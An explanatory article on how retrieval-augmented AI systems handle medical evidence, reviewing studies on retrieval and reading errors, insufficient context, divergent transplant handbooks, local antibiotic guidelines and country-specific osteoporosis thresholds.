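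| Passage | Similarity | Recency | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised CDC page, 2025 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Earlier CDC page, copied in 2021 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Study of 657,000 children, 2019 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.78 |

The revised page has the middle similarity score but easily ranks first. It would probably earn the bonus as well, because it contains the words "this webpage has been updated." If the developer also adds 0.2 for government sources, the revised page scores 1.25 and the study still scores 0.78, so the gap grows from 0.27 to 0.47. Both rules are reasonable for most medical questions, but here both favour the worse text.

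The earlier version of a page may not be available for comparison. A guideline body usually gives a new edition its own title and date, but a website can replace the text at the same address. A system that automatically downloads the latest version may overwrite accurate text with misleading text, whereas a corpus that had not been updated would still contain the accurate text. This is the reverse of stale-document poisoning, in which the outdated copy causes the error.

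Recording that the earlier wording stopped being the agency's position on 19 November 2025 would not solve the problem either. Large models usually follow such dates, and doing so here would lead them away from the better-supported answer. The date a publisher withdrew a statement is evidence of the publisher's position, but it does not establish whether the science changed.

One possible safeguard is to compare information from several official bodies. CBS News reported that other health agency pages about autism and vaccines had not changed by the afternoon after the revision. The American Academy of Pediatrics publicly rejected the revision. A system that retrieved these sources together could at least show the disagreement. But a majority vote among sources would fail after a genuine medical reversal, as in the stent example.

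It is better to check whether new evidence accompanies the change. The stent trials reported results from thousands of randomly assigned patients, but the CDC page presents no comparable evidence. The most recent review it quotes on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, from 2021, had found no new studies. The page also cites a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines that reported no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, but draws attention to a higher rate of one diagnosis in the supplementary tables. This difference in evidence can't be detected from publication dates or a government address. When an official page suddenly reverses its position, someone with medical training should read the evidence it cites before the new text enters the corpus.

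## Evidence that is missing or never found

Evidence can be missing from an answer because the corpus lacks it (a coverage gap), the retriever misses it (a search error) or the model leaves it out (a reading error). For example, a hospital's transplant handbook has a coverage gap if it lacks the answer to a question patients ask.

### What a doctor would see

In this invented example, a doctor asks an AI system whether a patient's age matters in deciding on a hemicraniectomy, an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve swelling after a large stroke. The national stroke guideline has separate advice for patients over 60, but the system's answer does not mention age.

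| Cause | What the answer may cite | What the doctor finds on checking |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus has no stroke guideline | A textbook chapter on brain swelling | The chapter is real but does not discuss age |
| The retriever misses the passage on age | Another section of the guideline | The advice on age is elsewhere in the same guideline |
| The model receives the passage but does not use it | Another section of the guideline | The same as in the row above |

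The answer could be worded identically in all three cases. *Re:CAP (2026)*, a paper on auditing retrieval, notes that operators often have only the final answers, from which they cannot tell a search error from a reading error. To tell which occurred, they need a log of the retrieved passages that also records which ones reached the model. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes "packing failure," in which the evidence is missing from the final text that the system gives the model.

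### Eighteen experts and 200 questions

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) examined each step separately. The study used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 exam-style cases modelled on the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers. The corpus combined PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, 18 textbooks and StatPearls, a collection of teaching articles for clinicians. MedCPT, a biomedical retriever, supplied 16 passages for each question.

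The researchers took 1,925 "must-have" statements from the reference answers to each question. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments. Nine checked which passages supported the statements and which passages the models had cited. The other nine, all medical residents or clinical fellows, checked whether the answers were correct and complete.

A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one must-have statement, even partially. By this standard, most of the retrieved passages were irrelevant:

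| Measure | Patient questions | Exam-style cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have statements with a supporting passage | 40% | 26% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the lower scores on exam-style cases to dense detail about symptoms and medical history, which can obscure what the question is about. Some patient questions failed for simpler reasons. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character.

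The models also selected poorly from the passages they received. GPT-4o cited an average of 4.4 retrieved passages per question, of which 1.8 were relevant, a precision of 41%. Its recall, the share of the relevant passages that it cited, was 49%. Llama's precision was 43% and its recall about 28%.

In Llama's answers, 38% of citations did not come from the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not verify 77% of those. For GPT-4o, the figures were 10% and 13%. A doctor who cannot find a cited paper has reason to doubt the citation, but a real paper on a related subject gives no such warning.

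### Answers with and without retrieval

Retrieval did not improve the answers overall. With retrieval, the share of answers free of factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share that covered every must-have statement fell by 2.5 percentage points for both models. With 200 questions, these drops amount to 12, 2 and, for each model, 5 answers, so chance could explain them. Llama's coverage of individual must-have statements fell more clearly, by 5.4 points. The study is stronger evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help than that it did harm.

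The effect depended on what happened to the evidence. This table shows the percentage of must-have statements that the answers covered, without and then with retrieval:

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2 → 71.7 | 50.5 → 56.9 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3 → 60.6 | 57.2 → 56.0 |
| Not retrieved | 64.2 → 62.1 | 51.3 → 44.8 |

When the search found no support for a fact, the models sometimes left it out even though they had included it without retrieval, perhaps because the other passages distracted them. A failed search can therefore lead to a worse answer than no search, especially with a small model.

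The last row combines coverage gaps with search errors, because the experts judged only the 16 retrieved passages and did not check what else the corpus contained. The experts also agreed less about factual accuracy (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about relevance (0.76).

Irrelevant passages can also introduce errors. In one case, GPT-4o correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal without retrieval, but called it abnormal with retrieval. Kim and colleagues attribute the error to a retrieved passage that gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL, which did not apply to the patient in the question.

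### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

Kim and colleagues tested two fixes. The first was a filter that removes irrelevant passages before the model reads them. They built it by training Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' relevance labels. It kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. GPT-4o, without this training, kept only 32% of the relevant passages.

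The second fix was to have the model draft an answer and use that draft, instead of the original question, as the search query. On one set of exam questions, this raised the share of passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%. The corpus had not changed, so at least some of the earlier shortfall came from the search. However, a wrong draft could lead the search towards documents that support the mistake.

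The researchers then tested both fixes together on five sets of medical questions, using between 1 and 32 passages. These are Llama's percentages of correct answers, with the best result for each method:

| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Both fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 66.0 | 76.2 |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0 | 64.2 | 63.1 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
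| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 18.0 | 21.8 |

The largest gain over no retrieval was 12.0 points, on MedMCQA, but ordinary retrieval with 32 passages provided 9.2 of them. The fixes made the most difference on MedQA, where they turned a small loss into a gain of 9.0 points. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It did not improve on the other three sets, where it already scored at least 86% without retrieval. The gains are somewhat larger than a developer should expect because they come from the best of six passage counts.

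### Guideline questions that retrieval helps answer

Two German studies found large benefits from retrieval. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) wrote 85 questions about two national guidelines, one on acute stroke and one on narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck. Their system divided the guidelines into 770 passages and gave the model five passages for each question. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 57.6% with it, while its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. The remaining answers were inaccurate but unlikely to cause harm. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 70.6% correctly with retrieval.

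The four models gave 50 wrong answers with retrieval, and the researchers attributed 40 of them to failed retrieval. In some cases, the system confused carotid surgery with stenting. In others, the software had made a table unreadable when extracting text from the PDF. The table is still readable in the original guideline, so a list of the documents in the corpus would not show that its contents are missing.

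Vach and colleagues also tested five retrievers on passages that were certainly in the corpus. A language model wrote a question from each of 384 passages, and the researchers counted how often the original passage was among the top five results. The best retriever, BM25, a keyword method, found it 82.0% of the time. The embedding model used in the main test found it 74.7% of the time, and the weakest retriever 34.1%. Real questions could be harder, because doctors write them without the passage in front of them. However, the test counted a miss even if another retrieved passage contained the answer.

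In the second study, on jaw and facial surgery, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cavity cancer (*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*). Content errors, meaning invented details or claims that contradict the guideline or established knowledge, appeared in 106 of 250 answers (42%) without retrieval and 10 of 250 (4%) with it. GPT-5's rate fell from 28% to 4%.

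Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged these errors without being told which answers had used retrieval. The researchers had planned to rely on three surgeons, but the surgeons could tell which answers used retrieval 98.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed the citations. The AI judge may have picked up on the same cues. Its scores agreed closely with the surgeons' ratings, but that does not rule out a shared bias.

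Retrieval improved accuracy by 0.64 points on average on a five-point scale. The gains were large for weaker models and not statistically significant for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which already scored above 4. The search had a recall of 92% in the top five passages. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, it scored 4.96 and made no content errors. The reference answers come from the guideline's March 2021 edition, so an answer based on newer evidence could count as an error.

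### Why the results differ

The German questions are about details of particular guidelines. The models had often not learned these details, but the guidelines contain them. Kim and colleagues used questions about general medicine, much of which GPT-4o had already learned, and searched tens of millions of documents. Retrieval can help more when the model has not learned a fact and the corpus contains it.

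In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 639 questions about unusual patients whom standard guidelines do not cover. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory and up to 82% when it could search 53,617 published case reports. The models still made many mistakes when given the report on which the question was based, so having the right evidence did not prevent reading errors.

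In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions and found that retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points. On one set of expert questions based on PubMed literature, however, PubMed retrieval raised Llama-3.1-8B's word-overlap score from 21.7 to 27.4. They conclude that the main problem is how models use evidence. However, overall scores cannot show whether retrieval found the needed passage.

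The results from *MAM-AI* (2026), a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, point more directly to reading errors. Its corpus contained a relevant passage for 96.5% of questions, yet adding retrieved passages lowered the score by 0.01 for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter one. The developers suggest that the larger model could already answer most of the questions without the passages, so they mainly interfered. The developers kept retrieval because it lets users trace advice to a source and allows the system to use local guidance.

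### Partial evidence and wrong guesses

If a doctor asks for a drug's dose in a child with kidney disease and the corpus has only the adult dose, the retriever will probably return the adult dose, which is relevant but does not answer the question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google and two universities, separates these two properties. Context is sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible, definitive answer, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Ideally, a model that lacks the information should abstain, for example by answering "I don't know."

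Adding context made models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Many of the new answers may be correct, so this is not necessarily harmful. Gemini's 100% rate was measured on a set of questions whose answers change over time, and the context was sufficient for 77.4% of them.

The harm is easier to see in a smaller set of 115 questions, for which people judged whether the context was sufficient. It was insufficient for 52 of them:

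| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the research, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. However, the first figure covers all the questions and the second only those with insufficient context, which may be harder.

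Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may increase a model's confidence, so it guesses when it would otherwise have abstained. A passage can also make one wrong answer look plausible, as the adult dose does in the example. *CLADE* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which a passage gives the category of the answer but not the answer itself. In medicine, this could be a passage that recommends "a beta-blocker" when the doctor has asked which one.

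Telling a model to abstain works much better when the evidence is plainly missing than when it is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this instruction on small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the passages lacked the answer, but 13.6% to 74.3% when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer.

A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. In Joren and colleagues' study, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient context, mostly because they had learned the answer in training. The researchers decided when a model should abstain by combining a sufficiency check with the model's estimate of its confidence. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10%, depending on the model and the questions.

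None of these questions were specifically medical. The check can also rate context as sufficient when the answer it supports is wrong. This matters for a medical corpus because an outdated guideline that clearly recommends beta-blockers after every heart attack would pass.

A newer Google system searches again when the context is insufficient. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system searches for "rashes" and finds the missing record. Searching again can find a record that the first search missed, but it doesn't help if no such record exists. In that case, the answer has to state that the records contain no information about allergies, not that the patient has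 none.

### Accurate sentences that mislead

An answer can mislead even when every sentence in it matches its source. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, tested 178 health searches on Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, two services that summarise web pages.

Some searches concerned 13 disputed diagnoses. When the researchers entered only the name of a condition, every answer from Google and Perplexity mentioned the dispute. When they asked for its symptoms, only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did. A patient could read an accurate list of claimed symptoms without learning that many doctors doubt the condition exists.

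The wording of a question also affected which sources the services used. The researchers asked why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. They compared the pages cited in the two answers using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared pages divided by the total number of different pages cited. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. Two answers that each cite seven pages and share two would score 2 / 12 = 0.17. A patient worried about an operation may therefore see mainly the evidence against it.

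Answers about complications rarely put the risks in context. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave any statistics on how often complications occur, while 6% and 10% mentioned the procedure's benefits. In some cases, the cited page contained the missing context. One answer about double mastectomy for cancer stated that many patients choose the operation to avoid the cancer returning, but left out the source's explanation that the operation offers no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations.

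Checking each sentence against its citation would not catch these omissions. Wong and colleagues recommend that systems consider why a patient is asking, what the source as a whole is meant to convey and how the patient is likely to understand the answer. For a question about complications, this could mean also explaining how common they are and what the operation achieves.

Wong and colleagues also consider the objection that a service should answer only what the user asks, since a patient who searches for complications may already know the benefits. They reply that people tend to look for health information that confirms their beliefs, and that specialists can use separate tools. The study shows what the services left out, but not how many people they misled, because it did not test what patients concluded from the answers.

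## One hospital's handbook as the source of advice

Transplant centres give patients handbooks about medicines, check-ups and when normal life can resume. A centre could use its own handbook as the corpus for a patient chatbot, and the advice would then depend on what that centre chose to write. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *When Documents Disagree*, measured how much the advice would depend on the handbook by using each of 102 handbooks from 23 US transplant centres to answer the same questions.

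### The same questions for every handbook

The 23 centres include 16 of the 20 largest US programmes. Their handbooks cover heart, lung, kidney, liver and pancreas transplants, and some deal only with the period before or after the operation. The 1,115 questions came from hospital websites, medical organisations, patient forums such as Reddit, and other public sources. The 311 general questions were used with every handbook, but each of the 804 organ-specific questions was used only with handbooks for the relevant organ.

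Each handbook served as a separate corpus. Software cut it into passages of up to 512 tokens and searched them both by keyword and by embedding. It then merged the two ranked lists by giving each passage a combined score:

score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

A passage that ranks third in both lists scores 0.0317, slightly more than one that ranks first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0307). A re-ranker picked the best five passages, and Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, answered using only those. If the passages did not contain the answer, the model had to reply that the handbook did not address the question.

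A language model then compared the answers two at a time and gave each pair one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | At least one handbook gives no answer | One centre gives dietary advice; the other's handbook has no such section |
| Consistent | Same recommendation | Both advise against grapefruit, which interacts with the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus |
| Complementary | Compatible, but different in detail or scope | One lists side effects; the other also explains how to manage them |
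| Divergent | Different in a clinically meaningful way | Exercise at 6 weeks after the transplant; exercise at 8–12 weeks |
| Contradictory | Directly opposed | One accepts living donors with an incompatible blood type; the other does not |

In the exercise example, a patient seven weeks after a transplant could start under one centre's advice but would have to wait another one to five weeks under the other's. The study has no reference answers, so it can show that two handbooks differ but not which is right. Both may be right if the centres treat different kinds of patients.

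### How often the answers differed

Both handbooks answered the question in 68,019 pairs. Of these pairs, 66.0% were complementary, 20.8% divergent, 13.0% consistent and 0.2% (143 pairs) contradictory. A filter that detects only direct contradictions would therefore miss almost all meaningful differences.

For each question, Li and colleagues divided the number of divergent and contradictory pairs by the number of pairs in which both handbooks answered. They then averaged this rate over the questions in each topic:

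| Topic | Average divergence rate | Questions with any divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and follow-up | 27.7% | 38.9% |
| Lifestyle and daily living | 23.5% | 40.4% |
| Reproductive health | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| Medications | 12.0% | 30.0% |
| Mental and emotional health | 8.7% | 19.6% |

Agreement varied far more between individual questions. All 28 pairs of heart handbooks that discussed the question agreed on whether blood type affects the waiting time, but 87.1% of pairs diverged on how often to have blood tests, with schedules ranging from weekly to every few months.

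Some of this disagreement is probably appropriate. The blood-test question was put to handbooks for all five organs, and a lung recipient may need a different schedule from a kidney recipient. The two answers that the researchers later printed for this question come from a kidney handbook and another centre's lung handbook, so the difference in organ may explain some of the disagreement between them.

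Divergence rates for individual centres ranged from 13.9% to 25.5%. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that some centres consistently depart from the norm because of their clinical philosophy or writing style. Their later paper, *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026), gives this only weak support. Handbooks from the same centre on different organs agreed slightly more often than handbooks from different centres on the same organ (86.1% against 83.7%). The difference shrank to 0.2 percentage points when the researchers used only short handbooks that the model had read in full.

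### What the judge counts as a difference

The 20.8% also depends on how the language model distinguishes an extra detail from a different recommendation. Two people labeled 200 pairs from the later study without seeing the model's labels. They agreed on 73% of pairs, and where they agreed, the model matched them 87.7% of the time. The model was almost perfect on absent and contradictory pairs but much less reliable on divergent and complementary ones. According to a companion paper on the method, *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026), 8 of the model's 18 errors were pairs that both people labeled complementary and the model labeled divergent.

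The procedure mattered even more. Normally the judge returned its label, its reasons and the subject of the disagreement together. When Li and colleagues asked for the label alone and collected the other details afterwards, only 4 of 40 pairs first labeled divergent kept that label, and 31 became complementary. The second procedure also used shortened answers, which may explain part of the shift. Still, "one in five" is better read as one judge's result than as a firm property of the handbooks. The human check also covered the larger model used in the later study, not the one that produced the 20.8%.

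### Missing answers

Of all 1,772,261 pairs of handbooks, 96.2% were counted as absent, meaning that at least one handbook in the pair gave no answer. The abstract of the first study incorrectly describes this figure as the share of "question-handbook pairs" that lack relevant content. If 20 of the 102 handbooks answer a general question, they form 190 of the 5,151 possible pairs, so 96.3% of the pairs are absent, although only 80% of the handbooks lack an answer.

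The rates for single handbooks are lower but still high. They range from 72.5% for lung questions to 85.6% for pancreas questions, and the rate for general questions is 90.5%. The average, weighted by the number of answers, is about 86%. Reproductive health is the worst topic, at 95.1%.

"Absent" means only that the system produced no answer. The retriever may have missed the passage, or the answer may be in a table or picture that the software could not read. The later study ran the same questions again with a better search and a larger model, Qwen3-32B. It supplied handbooks of up to 80,000 characters in full, so the search could not miss anything in those:

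| Measure | First study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers absent | about 86% | 73.6% |
| Single answers absent, reproductive health | 95.1% | 82.1% |
| Handbook pairs absent | 96.2% | 91.1% |
| Pairs in which both answered | 68,019 | 156,876 |
| Divergent, of those pairs | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| Contradictory, of those pairs | 0.2% | 0.06% |

The later system answered about 6,200 more combinations of question and handbook, so much of the apparent gap in coverage was probably due to search or reading errors. The researchers changed the search, the answering model and the judge at once, so they cannot tell how much each change contributed. Some of the new answers may also be wrong.

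The new answers also changed the result for pregnancy. In the first study, few handbooks covered reproductive health, but those that did agreed with each other more often than handbooks did on any other large topic. In the later study, handbooks differed most often on the timing of pregnancy after a transplant, with 3,447 pairs across 90 questions. The handbooks may have appeared to agree in the first study because the system had found so few answers.

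Even if a handbook does omit a topic, there may be no gap in the patient's care. Li and colleagues note that patients also receive counselling and separate leaflets, and that a handbook for people awaiting a transplant may have no reason to cover pregnancy afterwards. The average absence rate for reproductive health was 90% in those handbooks and 78% in post-transplant handbooks. However, a chatbot that searches only the handbook cannot draw on the counselling or leaflets.

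### Choosing documents as a clinical decision

Li and colleagues conclude that selecting documents for such a system is an "implicit clinical decision." A developer who loads the handbook with the six-week rule has decided when every user may start exercising, perhaps without knowing that other centres give different advice. The system also has no source for anything the handbook leaves out.

Users have little chance of noticing that advice comes from a single hospital's handbook. The companion paper gives the example of a heart recipient who asks, three months after the operation, when international travel is safe again. Depending on the handbook, the answer might be after three, six or twelve months. Each answer would be equally fluent and have a genuine citation, and none would indicate that the waiting period was one centre's policy.

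The conclusion is sound, but it applies to every corpus, including a large one. If a developer pooled all 102 handbooks, the retriever would return whichever passage best matched the wording of the question, so two patients of the same surgeon could receive different advice because they phrased the question differently. Having the treating team choose the advice is better than selecting it by similarity score.

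### Reasons to use local documents

Hospitals have good reasons to write their own guidance. A national guideline may recommend a drug that is not on the hospital's formulary (its list of approved medicines), or a scan that needs equipment the hospital lacks. Local documents also include details that a national guideline can't, such as whom to call at night. A chatbot that uses the hospital's own handbook is also less likely to contradict what nurses tell their patients.

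The medical case for local guidance is strongest for antibiotics, because resistance differs from place to place. If, hypothetically, a common antibiotic failed against 5% of urinary infections in one city and 30% in another, it could be a sensible first choice in the first city and a poor one in the second. Hospitals in the two cities could then have different guidelines that were both correct.

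In *An antibiotic chatbot*, Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers only from the guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals. Using a small model, gpt-oss-20b, the system answered 186 of 200 simulated questions. Another language model judged 162 of those answers fully correct and 10 incorrect. Without the guidelines, gpt-oss-20b got 21 of the same 186 questions fully correct, and GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, got 92 of all 200 fully correct.

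Those comparisons show how much of the local guidance a general model lacks, but not that GPT-5.4's other answers were medically unsound. The judge probably used the Oxford guidelines as its standard, so it would have marked an answer that suited another hospital as wrong.

The test also showed that small corpora leave many questions uncovered. Infection specialists reviewed the system's answers to 66 questions written by people, nine of which the guidelines did not cover. The system recognised only five of the nine as outside the guidelines. Of the answers to the other 57 questions, 46 were fully correct and 10 were partially correct.

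Staff at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan have had access since September 2026 to a system that runs entirely inside the hospital's network. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's model, Kimi K2.6, answered 10.7% of 180 questions correctly without documents. It answered 81.3% correctly with ten passages from a single keyword search, and 97.2% when it could search, read and run code for itself.

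The last gain came from questions that require filtering or counting, such as finding every billing category with a stay above a certain length. A fixed set of ten passages cannot answer those reliably. The developers wrote the questions themselves. Only about 18% of the files were hospital manuals and computer help pages, and most of the rest were national billing rules and clinical guidelines, so the result tests more than local advice. The mixture is still reasonable, because a hospital does not need to rewrite national rules that it follows unchanged.

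A Brazilian test was less demanding. In *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026) used a São Paulo hospital's antibiotic guide and ten simulated cases. They report that the system retrieved the right protocol 83% of the time. Their instructions to the model were hard to reconcile. They allowed it to consult papers and websites when the guide had no answer, but told it not to recommend any drug outside the guide. A system built on local documents needs one clear rule for handling questions those documents don't answer.

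### Moving a system to another hospital

A second hospital that adopts the software could load its own documents or the first hospital's. Most of the evidence is about the software.

Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, applied the same methods to guidelines from University College London Hospitals, an NHS trust in Somerset, and NICE. In the most successful method, the model picks the relevant guideline, then returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question. Ordinary software prints those lines, so the model cannot invent or reword a dose, although it can still leave out a line that matters. This method worked best on short, protocol-like documents, while others had advantages on wordier ones. A hospital that adopts the software should therefore test it on its own guidelines.

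Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation for 10 Large Language Models*, had their system assess fitness for surgery in the same 14 invented cases using either 35 protocols from a Singapore hospital or 23 international guidelines. It did about equally well with both. However, the hospital had adapted its protocols from international standards, so the two sets may rarely have disagreed on these cases. The models are also several generations old.

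Only one of these studies tested local material at another hospital. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, built a pneumonia system that retrieves national guidance and the five most similar past cases, with the antibiotics used, and follows rules written by doctors. They developed it at one Beijing hospital and tried it on 98 patients at another, comparing its choices with those of two respiratory physicians. Its F1 score for choosing antibiotics was 0.81 at the first hospital and 0.86 at the second.

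It is unusual for results to improve at a second hospital, and the researchers suggest that they did here because the cases were simpler. The second hospital's patients were younger, fewer had liver or kidney problems, and quinolones made up 72% of the antibiotics, compared with 53% in the test at the first hospital. Both hospitals are in the same city and follow the same national guidelines, so the study provides little evidence about performance in a region with different antibiotic resistance, let alone another country. The study also did not test whether the second hospital's own past cases would have worked better.

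None of these studies applied one hospital's written rules unchanged at another and scored the answers against the second hospital's rules, but the transplant handbooks allow a rough estimate of the result. In the later study, when handbooks on the same organ from different centres both answered a question, 83.7% of comparisons were consistent or complementary. If a centre used another's handbook for its chatbot, about one in six answers to questions that both handbooks cover might differ meaningfully from its own advice. This estimate relies on the same language-model judge and on handbooks for patients. The rate could be quite different for clinicians' protocols, which contain doses and thresholds that handbooks often omit.

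## One country's guidelines applied in another

Guidelines differ between countries as well as between hospitals. If an AI system gives a doctor in Munich the American recommendation, the advice may be wrong under the rules the doctor follows, even if the system quotes a current guideline accurately.

### Osteoporosis in the US and in German-speaking countries

Osteoporosis weakens bones so that they break easily. Drugs can lower the risk of a fracture, so guidelines have to set the level of risk at which treatment should start. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) use the disease to show that guidelines can differ even when they draw on the same international research. The American guideline combines bone density with FRAX, a calculator that estimates fracture risk from about ten facts about the patient. The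 guideline for German-speaking countries comes from the DVO, an umbrella organisation of bone-health societies, and has its own calculator, which uses about 50 variables besides bone density, age and sex.

The thresholds for treatment differ too. According to *Prevalence of Low Bone Density and Fracture Risk*, an American foundation recommends treating people with moderately low bone density if their ten-year FRAX risk is at least 20% for a major fracture or 3% for a hip fracture. Other researchers have estimated that the German threshold for women corresponds to a FRAX risk of about 10% for a major fracture and 2.6% for a hip fracture.

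In this invented example, a 68-year-old woman has moderately low bone density and no earlier fractures. FRAX estimates her risk at 14% for a major fracture and 2.8% for a hip fracture. Both figures are below the American thresholds and above the German ones, so a doctor in Boston would probably not prescribe a drug and a doctor in Munich might.

The percentages are also easy to confuse because they cover different periods. As Pfeil and Lange (2024), in *Update DVO-Leitlinie 2023*, describe, the DVO changed from ten-year to three-year risk in October 2023. The table takes the older German threshold from *Treatment thresholds and minimal clinically important effect sizes of antiosteoporotic medication* and the newer one from *Recommendations for the optimal use of bone forming agents in osteoporosis*:

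| Guideline | Risk at which drugs become an option | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US | 20% for a major fracture or 3% for a hip fracture | 10 years |
| DVO, older edition | 30% for a hip or spinal fracture | 10 years |
| DVO, 2023 edition | 3% | 3 years |

A retrieved passage that sets the threshold at 3% could therefore come from either country. If the period appears only in a heading that the software has cut off, neither the model nor the doctor can identify which risk the figure refers to.

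### Why the same research leads to different advice

Disease rates explain part of the difference. FRAX has a separate version for each country, calibrated to local rates of fracture and death, as *Similarities and differences between European guidelines for the management of postmenopausal osteoporosis* explains. The same woman could get a different risk estimate if she moved abroad.

Guidelines also depend on values. More than half of the world's 150 or so osteoporosis guidelines use FRAX, but *An overview of the use of the fracture risk assessment tool (FRAX)* notes that countries differ in how they use its result to decide on treatment. Even when a trial has shown how many fractures a drug prevents, guideline writers still have to judge how many prevented fractures justify the cost and side effects of treating everyone above a certain risk.

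Guidelines also differ between countries because of equipment, cost and law. A French medical thesis, *Le centrisme américain dans la capacité des grands modèles de langage* (Bazerbachi, 2026), compares advice on suspected stroke. France's national health authority recommends MRI, the most sensitive test, while the American College of Radiology recommends CT, which is easier to get. In France, a CT scan costs about €100 and an MRI scan €250 to €300. French law also requires a further test to confirm brain death even when the clinical diagnosis is clear, whereas American rules require one only if doctors cannot make the diagnosis clinically.

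Drug approvals add to these differences, since a guideline can hardly recommend a medicine that local doctors cannot prescribe.

A document's language doesn't reliably show where its advice applies. Austria has its own 2024 guideline, *Osteoporosis*, which uses FRAX with thresholds specific to Austria. A system that selected documents because they were in German could therefore give a doctor in Vienna the DVO's rules, or a doctor in Munich the Austrian ones.

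### Testing models on regional differences

The largest test of regional mismatch, reported in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026), used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians with a separate article, or monograph, on each condition. The researchers had 354 monographs in their US editions, which focus on American guidelines, and 82 in International editions, which also draw on guidelines from the UK, Europe, Australasia and elsewhere. Some of the International editions rely mainly on British and European sources.

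A language model compared the two editions of each of the 82 topics and listed the clinical differences, such as a different first-choice drug or dose limit. After a check against the original text, it turned each difference into a patient case with two sets of grading criteria, one for each edition. This produced 731 pairs.

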